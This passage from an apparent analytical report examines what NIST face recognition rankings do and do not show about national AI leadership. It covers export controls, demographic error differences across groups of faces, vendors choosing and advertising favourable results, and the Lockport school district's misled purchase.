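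Ding's historical cases follow this pattern. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy by using machine tools across many manufacturing industries. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips, while American businesses adopted computers more widely. Ding attributes the difference mainly to training large numbers of ordinary engineers, which a few star laboratories cannot replace. He has also argued that China does much better on measures of invention than of adoption, so observers who look only at its best companies overestimate it.

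If Ding is right, ranking first in NIST's table is weak evidence of a country's economic strength. The table shows who built the most accurate algorithm for one application of machine learning. A country's companies could rank first every year even if most of its factories and hospitals used no machine learning.

Ding's theory is about long-run economic growth, and it doesn't cover kinds of power that don't depend on wide adoption. A government that wants to track dissidents or spot foreign agents at its borders needs one good supplier and access to enough cameras, whether or not the rest of the economy has modernized. A lead in accuracy is useful to that government immediately.

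China was also doing well at adopting face recognition. By 2017, China Merchants Bank was using Yitu's software to let customers in several cities withdraw cash with their faces. Researchers from MIT and Harvard later found that Chinese companies lead the world in exporting face recognition, according to a summary by MIT News. Price and financing may matter as much to foreign buyers as accuracy, but the rankings and exports together support the claim that China was a leader in face recognition. Showing that it was ahead in AI or in technology generally would require evidence from other fields.

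### The exclusion bill and the Entity List

A 2019 draft bill by Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, would have barred companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from NIST's face recognition test, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics companies from China and Russia could be banned from NIST FRVT*. The *South China Morning Post* obtained the draft through a freedom of information request. No Iranian or North Korean company appears ever to have entered the test. The bill would also have required a report on how foreign governments use face recognition and other AI to repress their citizens. NIST received the draft for comment in May, and one of its officials told colleagues by email to expect such concerns to recur.

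There was a reasonable case for the ban. A high rank in an American government test helps a company sell surveillance systems, including to governments that persecute minorities, and NIST does the testing for free. But the test also gave the US government regular measurements of software that its rivals submitted themselves. A ban would have ended those measurements without making the software any worse.

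Excluding the Chinese and Russian entries would also have made American companies look better. In the April 2019 visa results, Ever AI was the eleventh-best developer. Without those entries, it would have ranked third, behind Tech5 and Imperial College London, though its error rate would have been the same.

One analyst thought the bill was nearly certain to pass eventually, but no ban took effect. Instead, in October 2019 the Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department, added Yitu, SenseTime, Megvii, Hikvision and several other Chinese companies to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organizations on it. The department cited their role in human rights abuses against Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. Four weeks earlier, Biometric Update had reported that Yitu ranked first in three categories of NIST's verification test and Hikvision in one.

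The Entity List controls what American suppliers may send to a company, but a listed company can still submit software to NIST for testing. In March 2020, NIST published new results for China Electronics Import-Export Corporation, NTechLab and VisionLabs (NIST, 2020). That August, the Beijing company Deep Glint led the verification table (Biometric Update, *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*), and seven of the ten best entries were Chinese (Biometric Update, article on Rank One's results).

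Megvii also continued to enter algorithms. Biometric Update's *Newer algorithms join incumbent facial recognition developers among accuracy leaders* listed a new one among the leaders of the search test in July 2023. The next year, the Department of Defense added the company to a separate list of firms it accuses of supporting China's military.

These results do not show whether the export controls worked. Restrictions on American components can raise a company's costs or slow its growth abroad without affecting the accuracy of a small program it sends to NIST. The controls could also lead a company to stop submitting programs, and its disappearance from the table would look the same as a loss of ability.

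### Accuracy and trust in the supplier

A 2025 dispute over fingerprint scanners concerned the difference between a product that performs well and a supplier that a buyer can trust. The FBI lists scanners that meet its image-quality standards so that police forces know which devices produce prints its identification system can use. In July 2025, the leaders of the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) wrote to the FBI's director to object that the list included products from 32 Chinese companies. One was a single-finger Hikvision scanner that the FBI had certified that year, although US law bars federal agencies from buying Hikvision's video surveillance equipment.

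The committee argued that certification gives a company an FBI "seal of approval" to use in its marketing, and that buyers may take a good test result as a sign that the product is safe. It did not dispute the image quality. It asked the FBI to check the Chinese companies against existing sanctions lists and to write a policy on certifying products from foreign adversaries.

The committee linked 14 of the companies to Chinese intelligence agencies, state surveillance or firms under US sanctions, but its evidence was uneven. Miaxis supplies systems to the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, according to the letter. Wellcom had bribed police ministry officials in 2014 to get its fingerprint devices approved in China. But the evidence against the chipmaker BRMICRO was mostly that it had taken part in a conference that a police research institute helped organize. The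 letter gave no example of a certified scanner sending data to China or failing in use.

Even so, the FBI's test could not have resolved the committee's concern, because an examiner only scans fingers and measures the quality of the images. To decide whether to trust a supplier, a buyer has to know what else the device transmits, who writes its software updates, and whether a foreign government could force the company to change them.

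The same limit applies to face recognition because NIST tests only the algorithm, on its own computers, and never observes how the product behaves on a customer's network. The State Department could therefore accept Yitu's error rates as accurate and still refuse to consider Yitu for passports.

### The leaders from 2024 to 2026

By 2024, Chinese and Russian companies no longer held most of the top places. ID Tech's *Megvii, Middle Eastern Firms Crowd Top Rankings in NIST's Latest FRTE Report* (2024) lists the best results on visa photographs in March 2024, at a false match rate of one in 100,000.

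| Developer | Based in | FNMR |
|---|---|---|
| Megvii | China | 0.03% |
| Viante | United Arab Emirates | 0.03% |
| Recognito | United Arab Emirates | 0.03% |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | 0.04% |
| QazSmartVision.AI | Kazakhstan | 0.05% |
| Paravision | United States | 0.05% |

Paravision is the new name of Ever AI, so the same company was the top American one in both 2019 and 2024. In 2019 it missed 13 more pairs in every 1,000 than the top Chinese company. In 2024 the difference was two in every 10,000. NIST's limit on false matches was ten times looser in 2024, which accounts for some of the change, but the gap had become too small to matter to most buyers or to support any conclusion about the countries.

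That October, QazSmartVision had the most accurate algorithm in four categories, including pairs of mugshots and pairs of border photographs, according to Biometric Update's *QazSmartVision shows out in NIST face biometrics, image quality testing*. The startup is from Kazakhstan, a country of about 20 million people that few analysts count among the leaders in AI, yet it was ahead of every Chinese and American entrant on those tests. It is much more likely that a small team could now reach the top of this table with published methods and enough photographs than that Kazakhstan had become a leading power in machine learning. The same explanation applies equally to small teams in larger countries.

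The leaders have kept changing. In July 2025, Biometric Update reported that Viante and Innovatrics had joined the most accurate developers and that Paravision had improved in both verification and search. In March 2026, it reported that the main change near the top was a new algorithm from ROC. In August, Idemia came first in mugshot searches.

In September, a newcomer called TrueSight Laboratories rose to the top of the search table. Singal (2026), in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*, called it a "mystery American developer" and noted that it had also done well in its first verification test. Five days later, Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported that the leaders in verification were changing too. In late 2026, either France or the United States could be called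 the leading country, depending on the test.

### Where an algorithm was made

Even when one company clearly leads, its country is hard to determine. NIST publishes the name of the organization that submitted the software but, as Grother told Kaye, does not ask for source code or training data. It therefore cannot tell where the engineers worked, whose photographs they used, or whether the entrant built the algorithm or licensed it from someone else.

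Companies also spread their research across borders. In 2018 Yitu was expanding a laboratory in Silicon Valley led by Shuang Wu, who had commented on its prize. An improvement made there would have counted as a Chinese success. The April 2019 table lists a Panasonic research center in Singapore, which a reader could count as Singaporean or, like its parent company, Japanese.

The hardest entrant in that table to assign to a country is KanKan AI, whose algorithms are listed as "remarkai". KanKan is the face recognition technology of Remark, an American company. Biometric Update, drawing on an investigation by the news site Protocol, reported that Remark had launched KanKan through a series of shell companies and subsidiaries. Cities in China use KanKan's software, and Remark was bidding for contracts at 40 Chinese train stations while also seeking public contracts in the United States. Remark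 told American regulators that it bought "substantially all" of its hardware from an unnamed Chinese supplier. KanKan's NIST result could be listed under either country, but neither label would give an American transit agency the information it needs about the supplier.

Company filings and press investigations document Remark's links. ID Tech said only that Viante and Recognito were less well known than Megvii, and Singal called TrueSight a "mystery". An unfamiliar name gives a buyer reason to ask who owns the company and where its software comes from, but it isn't evidence of a hidden foreign owner.

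## How the faces in the test decide which country's algorithms lead

People recognize faces of their own race more accurately than faces of other races, which psychologists call the other-race effect. It appears between three and nine months of age, probably because babies see some kinds of faces far more often than others. Face recognition software also learns from examples, and developers in different countries may train it on different faces. If the software also has an other-race effect, a country's rank in NIST's test depends partly on who is in the photographs.

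### East Asian and Western algorithms in 2006

Phillips, Jiang and colleagues (2011), in *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, looked for the effect in algorithms entered in NIST's 2006 test. Five came from East Asia (two from China, two from Japan and one from Korea) and eight from the West (four from Germany, two from France and two from the United States). The researchers fused each group into one algorithm. They put the scores on a common scale by subtracting each algorithm's median and dividing by a measure of its spread, then added the adjusted scores together. Comparing the fused scores depends less on any single company than comparing two leading products would.

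In the first experiment, the software compared studio portraits with pictures taken in ordinary light, for example in a corridor. Everyone pictured was between 18 and 35. The East Asian faces made up 4,858 same-person pairs and 200,256 different-person pairs, and the Caucasian faces made up 13,812 same-person pairs and about 3.3 million different-person pairs.

At the low false match rates that security applications need, the East Asian algorithm was more accurate than the Western one on East Asian faces and less accurate on Caucasian faces. The choice of photographs would therefore have determined which region ranked first. The gap was widest at the strict end of the range, which went down to a false match rate of one in 10,000, and shrank at looser thresholds.

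The paper shows these results as curves without stating the rates. The effect is largest at a false match rate of one in 10,000, but the measurement is also least certain there because the East Asian pairs yield only about 20 false matches.

In the second experiment, Phillips and colleagues measured accuracy across all thresholds, including ones far too loose for security. They used 40 East Asian and 40 Caucasian pairs of medium difficulty, which about half the algorithms had judged correctly, and never paired a man with a woman. This time both fused algorithms, even the East Asian one, did better on Caucasian faces. The advantage was much larger for the Western algorithm, so the developers' region still mattered.

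Twenty-six students at a university in Dallas judged the same 80 pairs, seeing each for two seconds. The Caucasian students were much better with Caucasian faces, and the East Asian students were slightly better with East Asian ones. The race of the faces affected the students' accuracy less than the software's.

The looser thresholds may not be the only reason for the different result, because the researchers also changed the pairs. The first experiment used far more pairs, including some that differed in sex or age. But an earlier study of the same 2006 test used only matched pairs and found a general advantage for East Asian faces, as the first experiment did. Phillips and colleagues therefore think that strict thresholds were the main cause of that advantage.

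The researchers could only guess at the reason for the regional difference because developers had submitted compiled programs without their training data. All the developers had taken part in an earlier NIST exercise that used a common set of photographs, 70 percent showing Caucasian faces and 22 percent East Asian faces. The researchers' tentative explanation is that the East Asian developers added more East Asian faces of their own.

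### NIST's 2019 study of demographic effects

Eight years later, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were mugshots, border photographs, and portraits from applications for visas and immigration benefits. Only the mugshots had race labels. For the other images, the researchers used country of birth as a proxy for race, and they limited the analysis to 24 countries where the proxy is reasonable because there is little long-distance immigration.

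False positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. On the immigration portraits, which are of good quality, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. They were two to five times as common among women as among men, and more common among children and the elderly.

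For these figures, each algorithm compared images of different people at one fixed threshold, because working systems rarely adjust the threshold for each person. Grother and colleagues used mugshots to set each threshold to give a false match rate (FMR) of about one in 33,000. They then ran 195 billion comparisons between immigration portraits of different people. The table shows results for an Imperial College London algorithm and a Yitu algorithm on pairs of men aged 35 to 50 from the same country.

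| Both men born in | FMR, Imperial College | FMR, Yitu |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 31,000 |
| India | 1 in 3,800 | 1 in 22,000 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 5,400 |
| Japan | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 7,200 |
| China | 1 in 980 | 1 in 34,000 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 680 | 1 in 9,100 |
| Somalia | 1 in 150 | 1 in 400 |

Imperial's and Yitu's algorithms did equally well on Polish faces. Yitu's did just as well on Chinese faces, but Imperial's produced about 35 times as many false matches on them as Yitu's. Algorithms from several other Chinese developers, including Megvii, Hikvision and Dahua, had similarly low false match rates on East Asian faces. The high rates that most algorithms have on these faces are therefore avoidable.

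### How far NIST tested the explanation

Grother and colleagues suggest that the cause is training data, "or perhaps some other factor intrinsic to the development". Yitu told a meeting in London in 2017 that it trained on about a billion photographs of Chinese nationals, though nobody outside the company knows whether it also used photographs of other people.

NIST did not test this explanation. Testing it directly would mean training the same network twice, on different mixes of faces, and comparing the results. Grother and colleagues instead ran each program as its developer had submitted it, and they say they did not try to establish causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page, where the agency now publishes these measurements, still says only that false positives can differ when a group is under-represented in training.

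In the 2019 results, a developer's location was a poor predictor of which faces its algorithm handled well. The Chinese companies SenseTime and Deepglint had the usual high error rates on East Asian faces, and the few entrants from India and Bangladesh did no better than others on South Asian faces. Yitu had a lower error rate than Imperial on Ghanaian faces, which training on Chinese faces would not obviously explain. Training data could still be the cause, since a developer's location is an unreliable guide to what its algorithm has learned. A developer in Beijing or Dhaka can download the same public collections of faces as one in London.

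Some high false match rates probably came from a calibration problem rather than the training data. Algorithms from SenseTime, the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology and Panasonic's Singapore laboratory gave too many false matches for faces from nearly every country. NIST tells the software what kind of picture it is receiving, and these algorithms may have scored mugshots and portraits on different scales, so a threshold set on one kind would be wrong for the other. A reader who saw only the results for Chinese faces might have blamed the training data.

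### Differences that remain in 2026

In his June 2026 talk, Grother showed the same kind of measurement for men aged 20 to 35, using an algorithm by the Slovak company Innovatrics. The FMR was one in 24,000 for pairs of men born in Poland, about one in 3,900 for China, one in 1,600 for Vietnam and one in 1,550 for Ghana. A Vietnamese man was 15 times as likely as a Polish man to match a stranger from his own country. In 2019 nearly all algorithms, including those made in China and the United States, came close to their target rate on Eastern European faces, so Slovakia being next door to Poland may not explain the good Polish figure.

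In August 2026, Singal (2026) described competition as shifting toward demographics and difficult pictures because the leaders' overall scores were converging, in *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening*. A month later, Singal reported that demographic disparities in verification persisted. NIST separately tests software that estimates a person's age from a photograph. Singal (2026) reported that the ranking of those algorithms changes with the demographic groups and with the weight given to each age, in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*.

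### Why the mix of faces can change the winner

Suppose algorithm W has an FMR of one in 100,000 on group A and one in 5,000 on group B. Algorithm E has one in 20,000 on group A and one in 50,000 on group B. Per million comparisons, W produces 10 false matches on A and 200 on B, while E produces 50 and 20. If a share b of the comparisons is within group B and the rest are within group A, the two averages are equal when

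10(1 − b) + 200b = 50(1 − b) + 20b

which gives b = 2/11, or about 18 percent.

| Share of comparisons within group B | False matches per million, W | False matches per million, E |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 50 |
| 5% | 19.5 | 48.5 |
| 18.2% | 44.5 | 44.5 |
| 50% | 105 | 35 |
| 100% | 200 | 20 |

Each program stays the same from row to row. A tester with 5 percent of comparisons in group B would report that W is more than twice as good as E, while one with 50 percent would report that E is three times as good as W.

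The result also depends on how the tester pairs people. If the tester pairs them at random from the whole pool, many comparisons are between someone in A and someone in B, and these seldom produce a false match. Ignoring those few false matches, the averages are equal when B makes up about 32 percent of the pool, because that is the share at which pairs within B make up 18 percent of all same-group pairs. A pool that is one-quarter B would therefore favor W under random pairing, but E if the tester compared people only with others in their own group.

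Random pairing also makes software look safer than it is. Grother and colleagues found that comparing people of the same sex, age group and country raised the false match rate (FMR) more than tenfold in every country. An impostor would look for a stolen passport whose owner resembles him, so matched pairs are closer to the real risk. NIST compares people of the same sex, age group and region of birth when it measures demographic differences.

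NIST's main verification table ranks algorithms by their misses at a fixed overall false match rate, so a high rate in one group affects the ranking through the threshold. With an even mix of A and B, W averages 105 false matches per million. If the test allows only 35, W's threshold has to rise enough to eliminate two-thirds of them. The higher threshold applies to everyone, so W misses more genuine pairs in both groups and falls in the ranking. On a test with only group A, W could lower its threshold and miss fewer genuine pairs.

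Similar false match rates across countries may help explain why Yitu led in April 2019 on visa photographs, which come from many countries, but not on American mugshots. An algorithm with similar rates everywhere does not need a high threshold to compensate for a few groups with high rates. The evidence is weak, though, because SenseTime also ranked higher on visa photographs than on mugshots, despite its high false match rates across East Asia. The two sets also differ in picture quality, not only in the people they show.

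### Buying a system and comparing countries

A fixed set of faces makes results comparable between entrants and across years. If the faces also resemble the people a buyer serves, the ranking is right for that buyer. An American border agency that sees mostly group A should prefer W, whether W is good because of clever engineering or because its developer had many photographs of group A.

The same ranking may be wrong for a buyer who serves a different population from the one tested. Phillips and colleagues recommend testing on faces that match the population expected at the site, and Grother and colleagues tell owners to measure their algorithm on their own images, with a testing laboratory if necessary. A bank in Hanoi that chose Imperial's algorithm because of its results on Polish faces would have had a false match rate more than 40 times as high as it expected.

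Even on the right population, an average can hide a serious problem. With 5 percent of comparisons in group B, W has the better average, but more than half of its false matches come from that 5 percent. The buyer has to decide whether that is acceptable, especially in police searches, where a false match can lead to an arrest.

A test that compares nations could reasonably use American mugshots, Chinese identity card photos or a sample of the world's population, and each could put a different country's algorithms in the lead. There is no particular customer whose population could determine the right mix of faces. Governments that compare AI models face a similar choice when they decide which benchmarks to include.

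It is reasonable to treat a huge collection of Chinese faces as a national strength, and not correct for it, when comparing which country can build the best system for use in China. But the collection may be of little help in building a system for Nigeria, so the same country would not necessarily build the best one there.

The mix of faces doesn't affect which algorithm leads if one has lower error rates in every group. Yitu's FMR was at least slightly lower than Imperial's in all seven countries in the table above, so no mixture of those comparisons would put Imperial ahead on false matches. Calling Yitu's algorithm better overall would also require its miss rate for each group at the same threshold.

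NIST now publishes much of the data needed for such a comparison. For each verification algorithm, it lists the lowest and highest false match rates of any demographic group, and the ratio of the East Asian rate to the Eastern European rate. To calculate that ratio, NIST gives equal weight to five age groups and two sexes in each region, so the number of photographs from each group does not affect it. Readers can use these figures to check whether a lead holds across groups, which a company's position in the main table cannot show.

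## How vendors prepare for the test and advertise the results

Ranking first in NIST's test helps a developer sell its software, so developers work hard to do so. Much of that work goes into better algorithms, which also benefit customers. But NIST's rules also allow a developer to enter an algorithm that it never sells, pick the tests and dates that suit it, and advertise only its best results.

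### Improvements that carry over

If an algorithm has really improved, it should also do better on photographs outside NIST's test sets. Informal demonstrations by Grother suggest that this has happened. Recent algorithms match his pair of John Lennon photographs and those from 2014 did not, but this is weak evidence because developers train on pictures from the web and may have used many of Lennon. The searches with Grother's old photographs of himself are better evidence.

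Gains across many kinds of photograph also suggest general improvement, since tuning software to one set should mainly improve results on that set. In July 2025 Biometric Update reported that Paravision's new algorithm had reduced errors compared with the previous version by between 6.9 percent, when comparing border and kiosk photographs, and 66.6 percent, when searching mugshots for a face in full profile. However, Paravision chose which comparisons to publicize.

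### Entries that are not products

NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) requires only that an entry be stable and work with NIST's interface. The entry "need not be used in a production system or be commercially available". *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2020) describes the algorithms in the search test as prototypes, mostly from the laboratories of commercial suppliers.

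This rule is useful because a company may need months to turn a new algorithm into a product, and testing the prototype gives buyers an early look at it. The rule also lets a company enter software that is too slow or too expensive for most customers to run.

Time limits restrict the size of the neural network a developer can submit. A larger network is usually more accurate but takes longer to turn a photograph into a template, and NIST sends back software that is too slow. In its fingerprint test, NIST (2026) allows 3 seconds to process a print of one index finger and 30 seconds for a set of all ten fingers. Speed within the limit does not affect the accuracy ranking, so a developer who wants first place has a reason to use most of the time allowed.

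Customers often need a faster version. A police force with 10 million photographs would need 116 days to make the templates on one processor if each took a second, but less than 12 days if each took a tenth of a second. The force might reasonably buy the faster version and accept more errors.

Faster algorithms can make many more errors. Grother and colleagues report that NEC's algorithm NEC-0 prepared templates much faster than its NEC-2 but missed twenty times as many of the people it should have found. The German company Dermalog also entered a fast and a slow search algorithm, and the fast one was much less accurate. Versions from one developer usually differ less than algorithms from different developers, but a buyer still can't predict accuracy from the company's name alone.

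NEC and Dermalog did nothing improper, since NIST published the results of both versions. A company would be abusing the test if it advertised the score of a slow prototype while selling a weaker product. There seems to be no documented case of this in NIST's test, but outsiders would have trouble detecting one, because NIST does not check entries against the software that customers receive.

A vendor can remove some of the doubt by naming the product that contains the tested algorithm. Rank One, now ROC, did so for version 1.22 of its software kit, according to Biometric Update's *Rank One says latest NIST test results show its consistent face biometrics*. Buyers can then ask for that version in their contracts and test it on their own photographs.

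### Learning from a hidden test

NIST gives developers error rates for each kind of photograph, but it doesn't show them the photographs or tell them which pairs their software got wrong. In April 2025 Klare, of ROC, a leading developer, suggested that NIST analyze the errors that remain in the easier test sets and share the findings with vendors.

A developer can still learn from the error rates, although they alone don't let it memorize the faces in the test. If its software does badly on turned heads, it can collect more training pictures of turned heads, which benefits every customer. Over several entries, it may also discover that a certain way of enlarging small pictures suits NIST's visa photographs. That would help an agency with similar photographs but might do nothing for a casino.

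Repeated entries also give a developer more chances to be lucky, but with so many photographs the effect is tiny. Suppose a company submits 12 equally good algorithms to a test with a million same-person pairs, and each should miss 0.2 percent of them, or 2,000 pairs. Chance typically moves that number by about 45. The luckiest of the 12 would miss about 1,930 pairs, or 0.193 percent. In practice the benefit would be even smaller, since similar algorithms tend to fail on the same pairs. Luck of this size can decide the order of companies that are nearly tied, but it can't explain a large lead.

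Companies also don't seem to need years of feedback to reach the top. Singal reported that TrueSight Laboratories led the search table in September 2026, soon after its first verification test. Little is known about TrueSight, and its engineers may have learned from earlier entries at other companies. There is no public evidence that it gamed the test, though its sudden rise might make a competitor suspicious.

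One of NIST's older test sets was less well protected because its 2.5 million pictures, by press and amateur photographers, came from the internet. Grother and colleagues acknowledge that it was "not truly sequestered", although developers did not know which pictures it contained. A company that trained on web photographs could have used some of the same ones by accident.

Public academic test sets let developers tune their software to the test. Developers have the photographs and the correct answers, so they can run the test as often as they like, study every mistake and adjust the software until it stops making them. A high score may then partly reflect familiarity with those photographs.

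Grother and colleagues also object to what the best-known public sets measure. Labeled Faces in the Wild essentially uses the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the false match and false non-match rates are equal. At that threshold, an algorithm with an equal error rate of 1 percent wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100, so a search of 12 million people would produce about 120,000 false matches.

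MegaFace, a later and larger public set, tests searches, but its main measure is how often the right person comes first. That measure applies no threshold, so it does not show whether the software can return no match when the person is absent. A developer who optimized only for it could have overlooked the weakness of Microsoft's algorithm in NIST's 2018 test, where many correct matches scored too low to pass a strict threshold.

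### Choosing when to enter

A developer can test its software privately and wait to submit it to NIST until it expects a good result. No public record shows how many versions it rejected first. Some AI developers have selected models in a similar way, by testing private variants on chatbot leaderboards.

NIST also presents results in a way that makes weak entries less visible. According to Neurotechnology, vendors may now submit several verification algorithms every three months, while the summary table lists only one per developer. In 2020 NIST removed some algorithms from its verification report under a policy of listing two per developer. In 2021 it dropped search algorithms submitted before June 2018 from its current tables, though the archived editions still include them. These policies keep the tables readable, but a buyer who sees only the current tables won't know how many attempts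 a company needed.

Companies can also stop entering. Rank One pointed out that several prominent vendors had not submitted a verification algorithm for three years or more, and it advised buyers to avoid them. Rank One competes with those vendors, and an old entry can still perform well. Biometric Update's *STCon edges in among established facial recognition accuracy leaders in NIST 1:N* reported in 2026 that an algorithm QazSmartVision submitted at the end of 2024 still led several categories. But when a company has been absent for a long time, buyers have no independent measurement of its current products.

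### Several winners in one edition

NIST's search test has many categories, so several companies can truthfully claim first place at once. SEN News' *NEC Aces NIST 1N Test* lists the winners of an edition that NEC dates to January 2024. All eight categories used the same limit on false positives, three per 1,000 searches.

| Kind of search | Lowest miss rate |
|---|---|
| Mugshots, 12 million people | NEC |
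| Mugshots, 1.6 million people | SenseTime |
| Mugshots at least 12 years apart | NEC |
| Webcam pictures against mugshots | SenseTime |
| Full profiles against mugshots | CloudWalk |
| Border pictures against visa photographs | CloudWalk |
| Kiosk pictures against visa photographs | NEC |
| Border pictures at least 10 years apart | NEC |

NEC is Japanese, and SenseTime and CloudWalk are Chinese. Each could have announced that NIST had ranked its algorithm first, and a reader who saw only one announcement would have believed there was a single winner.

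Several companies are likely to share the first places even if all are equally good. If ten equally good companies competed in eight unrelated categories, on average between five and six would win at least one. NEC did better than this kind of luck would explain, because it also came second in three of the remaining categories and third in the last. Its claim to be the strongest entrant overall was reasonable. A company that won one category and did poorly in the others could use the same headline, but its claim would be much weaker.

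In March 2026 NEC (2026) announced that its technology was "ranked the world's most accurate", based on first places in four of eight categories in NIST's February edition. It had missed 0.06 percent of people in the search of 12 million. QazSmartVision also led several categories in that edition and could have announced a victory too. By August, Idemia was first in every mugshot search, including the one with 12 million people. NEC's announcement was accurate for February, but it would have misled a buyer who read it in September about which vendor was ahead.

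Companies can also decide for themselves which categories matter. IDEMIA Public Security called two that it had won the "most operationally significant", which may be true for a police force or border agency but not for an airport that uses unattended kiosks. It also said its fairness results let users be confident of complying with "the most demanding AI regulations in the world". NIST measures differences in error rates between groups but does not assess compliance with the law.

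### Smaller fields

A company that isn't first overall can claim a higher rank by comparing itself with fewer competitors. In March 2025, ROC (2025) announced that it was first in mugshot matching, under a headline about dominating NIST's test. Further down, it said that it ranked second in average error among Western providers. NEC lists itself as first that month in searching 12 million mugshots. Both companies can be right only if ROC meant a different mugshot test or didn't count NEC, which is Japanese.

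Comparing only Western companies is sensible for an American agency that can't or won't buy from China, but "Western" has no fixed meaning, and the label can make a rank sound much higher than it is. Biometric Update's *Trueface among Western facial recognition accuracy leaders with high scores* reports that Trueface placed 16th of 189 submissions in one category and 15th of 133 in another, and presented these results as top three among Western companies. Innovatrics called itself "number three" in the top ten for border searches, counting only companies that sell complete identification systems. Its algorithm ranked between 8th and 20th in the other categories.

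Smaller companies advertise lower positions too. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reported that Keyless celebrated 11th place in searches of mugshots with webcam pictures. Keyless's algorithm put the right person first in 99.93 percent of searches, according to NIST's investigation table, which applies no threshold.

### The default order of the table

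Klare observed in April 2025 that most people take the default order of NIST's verification table as the overall ranking, although it reflects results on only one of seven sets of photographs, the visa and border set. A company with limited engineering time therefore has a commercial reason to improve its results on those photographs first, even if its customers use other kinds.

He asked whether NIST should sort by the average error across all seven sets instead. ROC had advertised its average error two weeks earlier, so it had a stake in the answer. With an average, no single set would determine the order, but the hardest photographs would get most of the weight.

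The best error rates in October 2026 show how large this effect would be. They ranged from 0.14 to 0.28 percent in five kinds of comparison and reached 3.34 percent in the sixth, border and kiosk photographs. A company that matched the best rate in all six would average 0.73 percent, with about three-quarters of that coming from the kiosk comparison. Reducing kiosk errors by a tenth would lower the average more than eliminating every error on ordinary mugshots, so developers would have a reason to concentrate on kiosks.

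Any single ranking gives some customers' photographs more weight than others'. A buyer is better off sorting the table by the column closest to its own use, though some uses have no column. Klare pointed out that no continuing benchmark tested matching a selfie to an identity card, although banks and government agencies rely on it.

### The school district in Lockport

A vendor's description of its NIST results may also be wrong. The Lockport City School District in upstate New York hired a Canadian company, SN Technologies, to install cameras with face recognition and gun detection. The security system cost $3.8 million, according to Biometric Update's *NY State audit finds bidding for school facial recognition system was improper*.

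Vice's *Facial Recognition Company Lied to School District About Its Racist Tech* drew on hundreds of pages of emails between SN Technologies and the district. In August 2019 the company's chief executive, KC Flynn, told district officials that it licensed its algorithm from the French firm id3 Technologies and that the algorithm had ranked 49th of 139 in NIST's tests for racial bias. Grother told Vice that NIST had never tested an id3 algorithm matching that description, and that the company's numbers were "not even close" to NIST's. NIST did not publish its first report on demographic differences until that December, so it is unclear which ranking Flynn meant.

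That October, auditors from the accounting firm Freed Maxick compared the company's claims with NIST's results for the id3 algorithm.

| Misidentified, compared with white men | SN Technologies' claim | Auditors' finding |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 2 times as often | 4 times as often |
| Black women | 10 times as often | 16 times as often |

Flynn denied that the company had ever lied to or misled the district. He also said that the system was more than 99.9 percent accurate regardless of race or gender, and that the audit had verified this. That figure could be true even if the auditors' ratios were correct, because it barely reflects the difference that worried parents. At those ratios, if the software wrongly matched one white man in 100,000, it would wrongly match one Black man in 25,000 and one Black woman in 6,250, and still be more than 99.9 percent accurate for all three groups.

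The district had the information it needed to question the claims. Grother said he had warned one of its lawyers in 2019, and the auditors reported before the state approved the system that November. Lockport switched it on in January 2020 anyway. The NYCLU, a civil liberties group that represented parents in a lawsuit, argues in *This Company Sold Schools Facial Recognition Tech It Knew Was Racist* that school districts aren't equipped to judge such claims. That may be true of many districts, but Lockport had expert advice. The state legislature later passed a two-year moratorium on new systems in schools, according to Biometric Update's *NY school district allegedly misled about face biometrics systems racial bias*.

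### The statement on endorsement

Companies do not always include the required sentence saying that NIST's results are not an endorsement. NEC put it in a footnote to its 2026 announcement. The text of Idemia's August 2026 announcement and that of ROC's March 2025 announcement both omit it. NIST's 2021 agreement sets no penalty for leaving it out.

The sentence would not correct most of the problems described here even if every company used it. Readers would learn that NIST does not recommend the product, but they also need to know which algorithm NIST tested, in which category, on what date and against whom, and the agreement does not require companies to disclose any of that. The agreement also binds only the organization that signs it. In the Lockport case, id3 submitted the algorithm to NIST, but SN Technologies made the claims.

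### How much competition contributed

Defenders of the test can reply that the improvement brought by competition outweighs the harm of exaggerated advertising. HSToday's *Identity Technology Challenges Are Accelerating Long Term Results* describes government trials of several identity technologies in Maryland, in which face recognition gave the best results. It suggests that decades of independent testing and feedback from the government may be one reason. Face matching may also be easier than some of the other tasks, such as detecting whether a picture shows a live person, where attackers keep changing their methods.

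The history of the scores makes it hard to credit competition with most of the improvement. NIST was already testing companies against each other between 2010 and 2013, when progress was slow. The central idea behind the later gains, deep neural networks, came from outside NIST's test, from researchers working largely on press and social media pictures.

Competition probably helped the idea spread, since the published results showed everyone how far a company had fallen behind by keeping its old method. NIST also tested for very low false positive rates in very large galleries, which gave companies a reason to work on a problem that mattered to their government customers and that the public sets did not test. These benefits came from hidden photographs and published error rates. NIST could keep both and still require companies to name the product, category and date whenever they advertise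 a rank.

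## From test scores to airports, identity checks and police searches

Buyers use NIST's results to predict how software will work at their own airport gates or police stations. The prediction is less reliable when conditions there differ more from the test. The smallest difference is a new set of photographs. Larger ones include a different camera, people who are not posing, and staff who must decide what to do about a match.

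### Simulated flights

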